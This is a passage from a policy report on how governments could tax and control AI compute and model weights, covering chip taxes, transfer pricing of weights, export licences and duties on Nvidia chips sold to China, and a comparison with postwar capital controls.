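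The United States can tax Larkfield wherever the chips are. Since the start of 2026 it has taxed most of the profits of American companies' foreign subsidiaries at 12.6%, less a credit for 90% of the foreign income tax on them. On the $21 million of profit in D, that is about $2.6 million. Larkfield couldn't easily escape the tax by moving its headquarters, because under a 2004 law a company that reincorporates abroad with much the same shareholders generally still counts as American. But a new company could avoid the tax by starting abroad, and owners with large deductions pay little tax on their profits. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, compared with a legal rate of 21%.

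Brazil could tax the payments that Osier, a customer in Brazil, makes to Larkfield, even though Larkfield and its chips are both abroad. The tax would apply wherever the chips were, and customers are less likely to move than chips or owners.

| Charge based on | Collector | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Norway | The 4,000 chips and their power, whoever owns them | Chips that Larkfield moves or installs elsewhere |
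| Owner | United States | Larkfield's profits in any country | Foreign owners, and owners with no taxable profit |
| Customer | Brazil | What Osier pays, wherever the chips are | Training that Larkfield does for itself, and free services |

All three countries could tax the same cluster. Tax treaties and credits limit double taxation of income, but they generally don't cover a tax on chips. Larkfield could deduct Norway's $2.7 million tax as a business cost, but couldn't subtract that amount from its American tax bill.

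### Moving abroad to avoid a 2% tax

The usual objection to taxing chips by location is that the owner will move them. How much the owner would save depends on the price of electricity in the new country. Take a site with 100,000 chips at $30,000 each that draws a steady 150 megawatts:

tax: 100,000 × $30,000 × 2% = $60 million a year

electricity: 150,000 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.31 billion kWh a year

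$60 million ÷ 1.31 billion kWh ≈ 4.6 cents per kWh

Moving to a country with no chip tax would therefore save money only if electricity there cost less than 4.6 cents more per kilowatt-hour.

That is more than most differences in electricity tax between neighbouring countries. By Ilieva's figures for 2025, data centres in Sweden paid 4.0 cents of tax per kilowatt-hour, so this site would have saved about €35 million a year by being in Norway instead. Finland's general rate was 2.24 cents, but data centres paid a reduced rate of 0.05 cents. In April 2025, the Finnish government proposed moving them to the general rate, which would cost a site of this size about €29 million a year. Total electricity prices vary more than the taxes do. In 2024, industrial customers paid roughly 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in Texas and roughly 20 in California, a gap three times the size needed to cancel out the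 chip tax.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the move. At $2 per chip per hour, the site earns $4.8 million a day, so a shutdown of 12 or 13 days would cost as much in lost rent as a year's tax. The owner would also leave behind the building and its power equipment, which cost $1.5 billion at roughly $10 million per megawatt. In many places a new grid connection takes years. Under a contract like Ohio's, the owner might keep paying for 85% of its reserved capacity, or 127.5 megawatts, at an empty site. Moving the chips to another country could also require a US export licence.

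A 2% tax is therefore unlikely to drive out chips already in use. If the chips have two years of useful life left, moving them would save $120 million in tax, but a one-month shutdown would cost more than that.

New chips are easier to put elsewhere, because the company can choose a different country before it has paid for anything. Tax receipts could hold up well for a year or two while the next generation of chips went to other countries. If the world's AI compute kept growing at its recent rate, a country that kept all its chips but attracted no new ones would lose more than 60% of its share in a year.

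How far away the chips can be before customers object depends on the work. Light takes about 100 milliseconds to travel through fibre from Norway to Brazil and back. That delay hardly matters to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer, and it doesn't matter at all for a training run.

### How data centres have responded to taxes

Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity or water could prompt AI companies to look for the country with the lowest taxes. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Washington State in 2009. After the state changed how it taxed data-centre equipment, Microsoft moved its new cloud service, Azure, from its data centre there to other states before the commercial launch. The data centre stayed open for other work. A company with several sites can move computing between them in days, so a tax on computation or chip-hours could lose its base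 much faster than a tax on chips.

The best evidence on the effects of a tax of about 2% probably comes from American sales taxes. An exemption from a 5% sales tax on equipment that lasts four years is worth about 1.25% of the purchase price a year. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data-centre investment that received the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. The economist Timothy Bartik found a much weaker effect when he reviewed research on business incentives in general, concluding that they change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive them.

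The auditors' estimate may be more accurate for data centres, because equipment makes up so much of their cost and their customers can be far away. But the estimate is for companies choosing between Virginia and neighbouring states, which have similar laws, electricity and courts. A company leaving the United States would face larger differences in all of these, so companies should respond less to a national tax.

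European governments have responded to the competition in opposite ways. Sweden cut its electricity tax on data centres to the European minimum in 2017 but ended the concession in mid-2023, and Norway ended its own the same year. Lithuania exempts companies in its free economic zones, including data centres, from corporate income tax for ten years and halves the tax for another six. Investment continued in the countries that raised their taxes. Microsoft announced $3.2 billion of spending in Sweden in 2024, and in July 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a Norwegian site planned for 100,000 Nvidia chips. Taxes may still have had some effect, since demand for sites was rising almost everywhere, but cheap power and an available grid connection evidently outweighed a cent or two of tax.

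Ilieva suggests a minimum electricity tax for data centres across the European Union, so that member states could not undercut one another. A company could still choose Norway, which is outside the Union.

### When a server creates a taxable presence

A country that wants to tax a foreign company's profit from the chips, and not just the chips or the power they use, usually has to show that the company has a "permanent establishment" there. Most tax treaties follow the model convention of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. The convention defines a permanent establishment as a fixed place of business through which a company carries on all or part of its business.

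Under the OECD's commentary on the model, a website cannot be a place of business because it is only software and data. A server can be one, even with no staff on site, if it stays in one place for long enough and is at the company's disposal. It must also do a core part of the company's work rather than something preparatory or auxiliary, such as storing backup copies. Renting out computing power is the core of Larkfield's business, so the subsidiary that owns and operates the chips probably has a permanent establishment in Norway. Osier probably does not, because it buys computing time on a machine that somebody else operates. Not every government accepts the OECD's reading. Britain, for instance, has taken the view that a server alone does not give an online retailer a permanent establishment.

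Even with a permanent establishment, Norway can tax only the profit that belongs to that establishment. The OECD's method treats the Norwegian operation as a separate company and estimates what it would have earned. Profit from taking risks and managing contracts goes mainly to the place where people do that work, and none of them work at the Norwegian site. At Norway's 22% tax rate on profits, it would collect $4.6 million if it could claim the whole $21 million. If Larkfield persuaded Norway that the operation should earn only a 5% margin on its $49 million of annual costs, the tax would be about $540,000.

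### Taxing foreign sellers through their customers

Larkfield has no server in Brazil, so under the OECD model Brazil could not tax its profit. But Brazil and the United States have no income tax treaty, and Brazil has treated payments to foreign data centres as payments for services since 2014. The Brazilian customer normally has to withhold 15% income tax from such a payment, and other charges also apply. On Osier's $70 million, the income tax alone is $10.5 million, or half of Larkfield's profit. The tax is easy to collect because Osier is in Brazil, but it is charged without deducting Larkfield's costs, so Larkfield would probably insist on a higher rent.

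Value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption that businesses collect at each stage of production, is more common. About 170 countries have one, according to Bloomberg Government. Many of them require foreign companies to register and charge VAT on digital services sold to consumers. When the customer is a business, it usually calculates the VAT itself and deducts the same amount. At an illustrative rate of 20%, Osier would declare $14 million of VAT on the rent and deduct it in full. The government would collect the tax when Osier sold its $150 million of tokens, and would receive $30 million if all the buyers were Brazilian consumers.

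VAT therefore taxes AI services in the way Korinek and Lockwood recommend, without a new unit of account or a register of chips. Brazil is phasing in a VAT between 2026 and 2033. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that governments should extend VAT to digital services it doesn't yet cover, instead of creating an AI tax. That is good advice for a country that mainly buys AI, but VAT raises nothing from services sold abroad and doesn't help a government that wants to slow down training.

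Digital services taxes aim more narrowly at large foreign technology companies. France charges 3% on certain revenue from advertising, online marketplaces and the sale of users' data. Britain charges 2% on revenue from search engines, social media and marketplaces. Both taxes apply to revenue linked to users in the country, whether or not the company has an office or a server there. They generally don't cover renting out chips, and Larkfield would be far below their revenue thresholds of €750 million and £500 million. A government could write a similar tax for AI services, but it would have to expect conflict with the US government.

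The United States regards digital taxes as discrimination because most of the companies that pay them are American. In 2020 it announced 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods, then suspended them. In June 2025 Canada dropped its 3% tax the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Two months later Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes with new tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. A government that wants to build a national data centre has more to lose from the chip restrictions than from the tariffs. VAT is less open to the charge of discrimination because domestic sellers pay it too, but the Trump administration has also complained about it.

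### The global minimum tax

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15% on its profits in a country, governments may charge a top-up tax. The country where the profit arises has the first claim if it has passed a domestic top-up tax. Otherwise the parent company's country can collect it, and if that country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can.

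The tax exempts some profit in proportion to the group's payroll and tangible assets in the country. The allowance for assets is 7.4% of their book value in 2026 and will fall in steps to 5% by 2033. The allowance protects genuine investment, and few businesses have as many assets per employee as a data centre.

Suppose that the site with 100,000 chips is in a country with no profit tax and earns $600 million a year. Its owner writes off the $3 billion of chips over four years, so their average book value in the first year is about $2.6 billion. Ignoring the building and the small payroll, the top-up tax is:

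allowance: 7.4% × $2.625 billion ≈ $194 million

tax: 15% × ($600 million − $194 million) ≈ $61 million

The owner pays about 10% instead of 15%. By the fourth year, the average book value is $375 million and the allowance is only $25 million, so the tax rises to about $86 million on the same profit. The owner can restore the allowance by buying new chips. These figures assume the owner uses the chips to provide a service, because the rules restrict the allowance for assets that a company leases out.

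A yearly tax on chips would not count towards the 15% global minimum tax, because only taxes on income and some close substitutes do. If a country taxed chips but not profits, another government could therefore collect a top-up tax on the same site.

In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to a "side-by-side" arrangement for groups with a US parent. Other countries no longer collect top-up tax from such a group on profits it earns outside their borders, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum tax. The country where the profits are earned may still charge its domestic top-up tax.

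Congress removed the allowance for tangible assets from the American tax, starting in 2026. If the site's owner were American, it would owe the United States 12.6% of $600 million, or about $76 million. If the host country charged its $61 million first, the United States would credit 90% of that, or $55 million, and collect about $21 million. Most of the host's revenue would then come from the US Treasury rather than the company. A low-tax country that hosts American-owned chips therefore saves their owners very little by declining to charge the top-up.

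The arrangement makes the owner's nationality matter more. A French or Japanese group with the same site would face the full international system, including collection by its own government, while the tax on an American group depends on the host country and on Congress.

### The 15% share of H20 sales

The United States has also tried to take a share of chip sales to China. In August 2025 Trump said the government would allow Nvidia to sell its weakened H20 chips there in return for 15% of the revenue. According to Fortune (2025), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the deal as a model for other companies with sensitive technology to sell.

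The US plan to take 15% of Nvidia's China sales had no legal form that a tax collector could use. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that month that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* reports that Nvidia believed it didn't have to pay until it saw "a true regulatory document". The company also warned shareholders that a request for a percentage of its revenue could lead to lawsuits and help competitors that had no such arrangement.

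Nvidia sold about $60 million of H20s under the August licences, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), and 15 per cent of that is only $9 million.

### The 25% charge on H200-class chips

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced a similar bargain for better chips. The government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. This time the administration turned the fee into a customs duty. Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips from 15 January 2026. It relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

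The United States can collect an import duty on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for sale to China because the BIS licence terms require the chips to be tested in the United States first. The chips incur the duty when they arrive from Taiwan and go on to China after passing the test. Without the testing requirement, they could be shipped directly from Taiwan to China.

The duty falls almost entirely on chips bound for China, for two reasons. First, the proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public bodies and most other domestic uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the duty as a tariff on chips "not intended for use in the United States". Second, the proclamation rules out drawback, the refund that American customs normally gives when an importer re-exports goods. With drawback, Nvidia could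 have reclaimed nearly the whole duty when the chips left the country.

The duty may not cover chips that a company brings into a foreign-trade zone (a site that customs law treats as outside the country) and then exports. It applies to goods "entered for consumption", which these chips ordinarily are not. Nvidia does not appear to be relying on this gap, because it says in its annual report that any H200 shipped under the programme will be subject to the 25% tariff.

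Nvidia had sold no H200s under the programme when it filed that report. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue it reported for that quarter.

The duty on those chips would be $600 million if customs officers valued them at the price the Chinese buyers paid. But customs officers value goods as they arrive, and if Nvidia imports the chips from its own manufacturers, the relevant price may be closer to what it pays those manufacturers. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so production costs are roughly a quarter of the selling price, and a duty on that amount would be only about $150 million. Even four quarters at $600 million each would equal 0.6% of the $404 billion that the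 Congressional Budget Office expects the government to collect in corporate taxes in 2026.

The revenue also proved short-lived, since a charge on sales to a single country yields nothing once those sales stop. Kress said in November that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, but Beijing had restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion of licensed sales in a quarter. If they had all come through the United States at that value, the duty would have been $4.5 billion.

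The same proclamation could lead to a much larger tax on compute. It called for a report by July 2026 on the market for chips in American data centres, so that the president could decide whether to change the duty. If the exemption for those data centres ended, the duty on 100,000 imported chips for a new data centre, valued at $30,000 each, would be $750 million, due on delivery. A 2% yearly tax would take more than 12 years to raise as much, by which time the chips would be long obsolete.

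### The constitutional ban on export taxes

The administration had good reason to prefer a duty on imports, because Article I of the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has enforced this strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it barred the government from applying a tax on insurance premiums to insurance for exported goods. In *United States v. United States Shoe* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge based on the value of exported cargo. The government may still charge exporters for a service, but the fee has to match what the service costs. The harbour charge failed that test because harbour use doesn't rise in proportion to the value of the cargo.

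A 15% share of revenue clearly fails that test, since licensing a $10 million sale doesn't cost the government $1.5 million. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. The government could have argued that Nvidia agreed to the payment voluntarily, but that argument would have been weak because Nvidia could not sell without a licence.

The 25% duty is easier to defend, because the Constitution lets Congress tax imports and Section 232 gives some of that power to the president. The Supreme Court also held in *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904) that a general tax on manufacturing cheese applied to cheese made for export, so goods are not exempt from an ordinary tax just because they will later leave the country.

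But the cheese tax applied equally to cheese that stayed in the country. Here, nearly every chip that stays is exempt, while the others must enter under the terms of the licence, and the ban on drawback means the tax isn't refunded when they leave. A court looking at the practical effect could well conclude that this is an export tax collected on import. The national-security reasoning is also awkward, because the government's own licensing policy requires the imports it treats as a threat.

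The courts may never rule on the duty, because the obvious plaintiffs, Nvidia and AMD, both depend on BIS for their next licence. If either sued and won, the government might have to refund the duty, as it had to refund exporters after the harbour case.

The ban protects "articles", and a rented hour of computing is probably not one. The insurance case leaves some doubt, since the Court treated a tax on a service closely tied to exported goods as a tax on the goods. But when a Brazilian company rents chips in Virginia, no goods leave the country, so Congress could probably tax the rental, even though it could not tax the sale of the same chips to Brazil.

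## Tracking and taxing model weights

A trained model is even harder to track and tax like a physical good than a rented hour of computing, because its weights are a file that can be copied. A chip that Larkfield moves to Norway leaves the United States, and a register can record each owner. But if Larkfield sends its weights to Norway, it keeps an identical copy, and whoever receives the file can make more. The same model can be in ten countries at once, and an inspector at the original site would find nothing missing.

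A government could register each model's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the code. Developers routinely compress models or train them further, and the altered copies would no longer match the register even if they worked just as well.

### Sending and running a one-terabyte file

Take a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, which makes a file of one terabyte. Over a 10-gigabit line, the transfer takes:

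10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

On a 1-gigabit office connection it takes a little over two hours. A thief could also carry the file out on a pocket-sized drive.

Running the model requires enough chips to hold its weights in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 13 are just enough. An operator would probably use 16, or two standard servers, to leave room for users' conversations. Sixteen H100s cost about $544,000 and draw about 32 kilowatts with cooling, which an ordinary office building could supply. Their combined TPP is about 250,000, far below the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule on remote access starts to apply.

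Serving the public takes far more hardware. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per weight for each token, so this one needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, which is optimistic for this kind of work, 16 H100s produce about 3,200 tokens a second, enough to serve about 60 people at once at 50 tokens a second each. Serving a million people at once would take about 250,000 H100s, drawing 500 megawatts. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token, which could reduce the number of H100s to tens of thousands, but a government can still find a data centre of that size. A state therefore has some control over a company that offers a copied model to millions of people, but very little over a small group that runs it in private.

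### The American licence for closed weights

The United States has tried once to impose a general licence requirement on exports of model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added category 4E091 to the export control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the weights are the valuable part of a model because outsiders can often find or work out the rest of its design. It also warned that stolen weights could be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

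Larkfield's model, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was well below the threshold. Suppose Larkfield, still an American company, had trained a successor with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how the rule would have treated the successor, based on AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text.

| What Larkfield does with the new model | Treatment under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Sends the weights to Osier in Brazil | Licence needed, and BIS would presume denial |
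| Stores the weights at its own site in Norway | No licence if the site meets security standards |
| Lets Osier use the model over the internet | No new restriction |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | No licence |

Training the model abroad would not have avoided the rule. If the foreign data centre used controlled American chips, the resulting weights came under US law, and so did fine-tuned or compressed versions of them. Under the rule, cloud providers were also supposed to treat training such a model for a company from outside the United States and its 18 close partners as a "red flag", and to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

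The security standards required the weights to be kept on devices that no other organisation used. Any connection fast enough to leak them within six months had to run through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte file, this rule covers any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second. The 16-chip service above sends out only about 13 kilobytes of text a second, so a limit on outgoing data can slow a thief without affecting users.

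BIS does not generally control published technology, so it required no licence for open weights, which anyone could download. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains. If a developer would need 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match the best open model, the threshold would rise to that figure, and Larkfield's new model would no longer need a licence. This exemption was sensible, because restricting a model that is worse than a free one adds little security. But it apparently also let a developer in any country narrow the American control by publishing a better model.

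Companies never had to comply, because the head of BIS told officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The new administration said the rule "stifled American innovation". The category stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. There is therefore no record of how many licences BIS would have granted or whether the control would have stopped anyone.

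### A licence order for two models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two models without using 4E091. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, or to release them to foreign nationals inside the United States. The government had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards that might help hackers. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses this method exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

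Two weeks later the department let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted organisations use Mythos. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter that allowed this. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The legal dispute was mainly about use of the models over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt "releases" a model's technology, because the user never sees the weights. It says that giving someone access to the weights themselves probably is a release. Restricting only the weights would therefore have put the government in a stronger legal position, but foreign users could still have asked the models for help.

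### Whether licensing weights is worth it

A licence makes the most sense before the first copy leaves, because afterwards the government has no shipment to stop and cannot confirm that every copy has been deleted. It also lets the government set security conditions at the few companies that have the most powerful closed models. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export control law because they are the technology itself.

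A licensing requirement does not stop thieves, however, so almost all the protection against theft comes from the storage conditions. A government could impose those conditions directly, including on weights that never leave the country.

A control on weights can also hurt the developer's research. Under US law, giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology counts as an export, even within the United States. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out the researchers who would fix a dangerous model. The 2025 rule avoided much of this problem by exempting permanent employees of US and partner-country companies. The June letter had no such exemption at first.

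Another objection is constitutional. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. A company that challenged the June letter in court argued that the models were "informational materials", which American sanctions law generally protects.

Published weights are the hardest to track. A download produces no export declaration, and the site hosting the file may record only an internet address. The developer cannot recall the copies. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, although the 16-chip example shows that controlling them does little to restrict private use.

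Some export rules still apply to closed weights despite the removal of 4E091. BIS has long treated sending software abroad, or offering it for download there, as an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An American developer may therefore need a licence to send unpublished weights to an embargoed country, a blacklisted company or certain military users. BIS can also send another letter like the one in June. A transfer to an ordinary company in Brazil or Norway generally needs no licence, and the government has no routine way to learn about it.

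### Who owns the weights for tax purposes

A tax office's task is easier in one respect, because it can ignore the copies and look for the owner. Weights are an intangible asset, like software or a patent. Larkfield can sell its weights to its subsidiary in low-tax country D while the file stays on the same servers. Larkfield's operating companies then pay the subsidiary for the right to use the model. They deduct the payments in high-tax countries, and the subsidiary receives the income in country D.

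The main defence is the arm's-length rule, which requires affiliates to charge each other what independent companies would have agreed to. For a common product, a tax office can look up what others pay. But developers rarely sell the weights of a leading closed model outright, so the tax office usually has to estimate what the model will earn and how risky those earnings are. The training cost is a poor guide to a model's value, since a failed model may cost as much to train as a successful one.

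Under the OECD's guidelines, the companies that develop, improve, maintain, protect and exploit the asset must receive their share of the profit, and legal title alone does not entitle the subsidiary to it. If the subsidiary in D had no engineers and only provided money, it should earn little more than a return on that money. A group that wants to keep large profits in D therefore needs people there who actually make decisions about the model.

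### A $1.2 billion sale and $5 billion of income

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model in a country that taxes profits at 21%, then sells the weights for $1.2 billion to an affiliate in a country with no profit tax. The affiliate then earns $5 billion from the model after running costs. For simplicity, assume that the affiliate has enough staff to justify its profit, that the developer has not yet deducted the training cost, and that no other taxes or interest apply.

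tax with the sale: 21% × ($1.2 billion − $1 billion) = $42 million

tax without the sale: 21% × ($5 billion − $1 billion) = $840 million

The group saves $798 million. Whether the price was too low depends on what the developer could reasonably have expected. Suppose it forecast a 20% chance of earning $5 billion and an 80% chance of earning only $250 million:

0.2 × $5 billion + 0.8 × $0.25 billion = $1.2 billion

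If that forecast was fair, the price was right and the affiliate was lucky. But if the developer already had excellent test results and signed contracts that made the chance of success 60%, the same calculation gives a price of $3.1 billion.

| Price the tax office accepts | Developer's taxable gain | Tax at 21% | Profit left in the affiliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $42 million | $3.8 billion |
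| $3.1 billion | $2.1 billion | $441 million | $1.9 billion |
| $5 billion | $4 billion | $840 million | None |

Raising the price to $3.1 billion adds $399 million of tax. The last row is based entirely on hindsight. No independent buyer would pay $5 billion for a model that might earn only $250 million.

The OECD has guidance for "hard-to-value intangibles", which have no reliable comparison and highly uncertain earnings when they change hands. Leading models fit that description well. The guidance lets a tax office treat the actual $5 billion as evidence that the original price was wrong. The company can rebut this by producing its forecasts and showing that it could not have foreseen the result, or that it had given success a fair probability. The tax office should also accept the price if its own valuation differs by no more than 20%, which here means a valuation of up to $1.44 billion.

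American law relies more on hindsight. Since 1986 it has required payments for an intangible asset to be "commensurate with the income" it produces. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can generally adjust the price in later years if profits are more than 20% above or below the forecast.

An adjustment can also cause double taxation. If the affiliate's country taxed profits, both countries could tax the same $1.9 billion unless that country let the affiliate deduct the higher price.

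American developers now have less to gain from such a sale. The 12.6% US tax on foreign subsidiaries' profits would take about $479 million of the affiliate's $3.8 billion and reduce the group's saving to $319 million. Since 2026 the United States has also taxed much of the income that companies earn at home from foreign customers at only about 14%, so moving the weights abroad would save very little on that income.

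### Exit taxes

A company can also move weights without selling them, by transferring them to its own foreign branch or moving its tax residence. An exit tax treats the asset as sold at market value when it leaves. European Union members have had to charge one since 2020. If a French company moved to Ireland with a model that cost €1 billion and was worth €1.2 billion, France would tax the €200 million gain at 25%. The company could spread the €50 million tax over five years because it moved within the Union.

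US law has a similar rule for a company that transfers an intangible asset to its foreign subsidiary in exchange for shares. The rule treats the company as having sold the asset for yearly payments that depend on how much the asset is used or how much it earns.

These taxes stop companies from avoiding the arm's-length rule by not setting a price, but someone still has to value the model. A developer that leaves before its model has proved valuable will owe little.

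### What courts have done with software

Three American disputes show how widely the valuations can differ. In each, a US company shared future development costs with a foreign affiliate, which paid for the existing technology.

| Company and ruling | Affiliate's location | Company's price | IRS's valuation | Result in the US Tax Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veritas (2009) | Ireland | $118 million | $1.7 billion | Rejected the IRS's valuation |
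| Amazon (2017) | Luxembourg | $255 million | $3.5 billion | Largely agreed with Amazon |
| Facebook (2025) | Ireland | $6.3 billion | $19.9 billion | Set the price at about $7.8 billion |

The main dispute in the Veritas and Amazon cases was whether the affiliate had bought only the existing software or also a share in everything later developed from it. Amazon argued that its existing technology would lose its value over several years, while the IRS valued the European business as a whole and assumed it would last. Congress has since widened the definition of an intangible to include a company's workforce and goodwill, which helps the IRS. The price of an AI model would depend on the same question, because the weights may be out of date in a year, but the buyer may also get the data and methods behind the next model.

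A recent sale to an outsider can give a tax office better evidence of an asset's value. Microsoft bought the Israeli software company Gteko in 2006 for $90 million, and Gteko then sold its technology to Microsoft for about $26 million. In 2017 an Israeli court sided with the tax authority, which had used the $90 million as its starting point for valuing the technology. AI developers often sell shares to investors, which gives tax offices similar evidence, although a share price also reflects staff, customers and models that do not exist yet.

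These cases are also slow. The Facebook ruling came 15 years after the transfer. In October 2023 Microsoft disclosed that the IRS wanted another $28.9 billion in tax for 2004 to 2013, mostly over how the company had divided profits among its affiliates. Microsoft disputes the bill. A tax office can still collect after a model is obsolete, but by then it may struggle to work out what the developer knew on the day of the sale.

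There is no public evidence that any AI developer has moved model weights to a low-tax affiliate in this way. A developer with no taxable profit would save no tax immediately, and Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are in that position. Such a developer might still have a reason to sell the weights early, while the price is low and its losses can offset most of the gain.

A developer that publishes its weights has much less to sell, since an affiliate can't charge much for a file that anyone can download. Much of the income then goes to the companies that run the model for customers, and a government can tax those companies' profits, sales or chips.

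## How governments lost control of cross-border capital, and how compute compares

Governments faced many of the same problems with money before they faced them with chips. For decades after the Second World War, most governments restricted how much money their residents could send abroad. Most rich countries had lifted these restrictions by the early 1990s, some because people were getting around them and others because their governments no longer wanted them.

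### Controls under Bretton Woods

Capital controls are government limits or taxes on moving money and financial assets across borders. The 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which created the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave every IMF member the right to use them. Members were supposed to allow payments for ordinary trade, such as an importer's bill for wheat, but they could block the purchase of a foreign bond. *Writing the rules of global finance* (Abdelal, 2006) quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, one of the system's designers, telling the House of Lords that what had been "a heresy" was now "endorsed as orthodox."

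Governments wanted controls mainly because the same agreement fixed their exchange rates to the dollar. Suppose Britain wants an interest rate of 3% to reduce unemployment while American banks pay 5%. If money can move freely, investors sell pounds for dollars, and the Bank of England has to buy those pounds with its reserves until they run out or it raises the rate. Under what economists call the trilemma, a country can have only two of a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own interest rate. Obstfeld (2021), in *The Global Capital Market Reconsidered*, adds that Harry Dexter White, the chief American negotiator, also wanted to stop people from moving money abroad to escape "the burdens of social legislation".

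Britain's controls on cross-border capital took a lot of administration. The Treasury made the policy, the Bank of England ran the system, and commercial banks handled the daily decisions, much as know-your-customer rules would make cloud providers check their own customers. During the Second World War, an importer who paid for goods in advance had to fill in two copies of a form. One went to customs, and officials later matched it with the other copy and the customs entry to confirm that the goods had arrived. The Bank of England's history of the system, *The U.K. exchange control*, records that residents also had to register securities denominated in the most useful foreign currencies, which took more than a million forms. Residents could still send money freely to the sterling area, a group of mostly Commonwealth countries that began the war with similar controls.

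### How money got round the rules

Capital controls were weak where they relied on separating trade from capital, because traders could disguise capital movements as trade. The simplest way was to change the date of a payment. If a country imports $12 billion of goods a year and exports the same amount, and every importer pays a month early while every exporter collects a month late, its reserves fall by $2 billion even though trade hasn't changed. This was often legal. British rules gave most exporters six months to bring their earnings home, because a stricter limit would have interfered with normal business. The Bank of England's *Leads and Lags in Overseas Trade* concluded that official statistics could not separate these shifts from other causes of a fall in reserves.

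False invoices were illegal but hard to detect. An exporter might ship goods worth $1 million, invoice the customer for $800,000 and have the other $200,000 paid into a foreign account. An importer could overpay a supplier on an inflated invoice and have the supplier keep the difference for them. Patnaik, Sen Gupta and Shah (2011), in *Determinants of Trade Misinvoicing*, estimated the extent of the practice in 53 countries from 1980 to 2005 by comparing each country's reported exports and imports with the matching figures from its industrialised trading partners.

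| Countries | Misinvoicing compared with official capital flows | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 18% | about 3% |
| Industrialised | 11% | 1.8% |
| Developing | 37.9% | 7.6% |
| Mainland China | 66.5% | 7.7% |

Patnaik and colleagues found more misinvoicing in countries with stricter capital controls, after allowing for corruption and political instability. But their estimates of the amounts are probably too high. Their figure for Hong Kong, which had no capital controls in most of those years, is 67% of GDP, presumably because so many goods pass through its port on their way elsewhere. They also put American under-invoicing of exports at more than 14% in 1980, six years after the United States abolished its controls. VoxEU's *The trade data gap* warns that such statistics can suggest wrongdoing in general but can't prove it in a particular case. This also applies to the gap between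 Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments.

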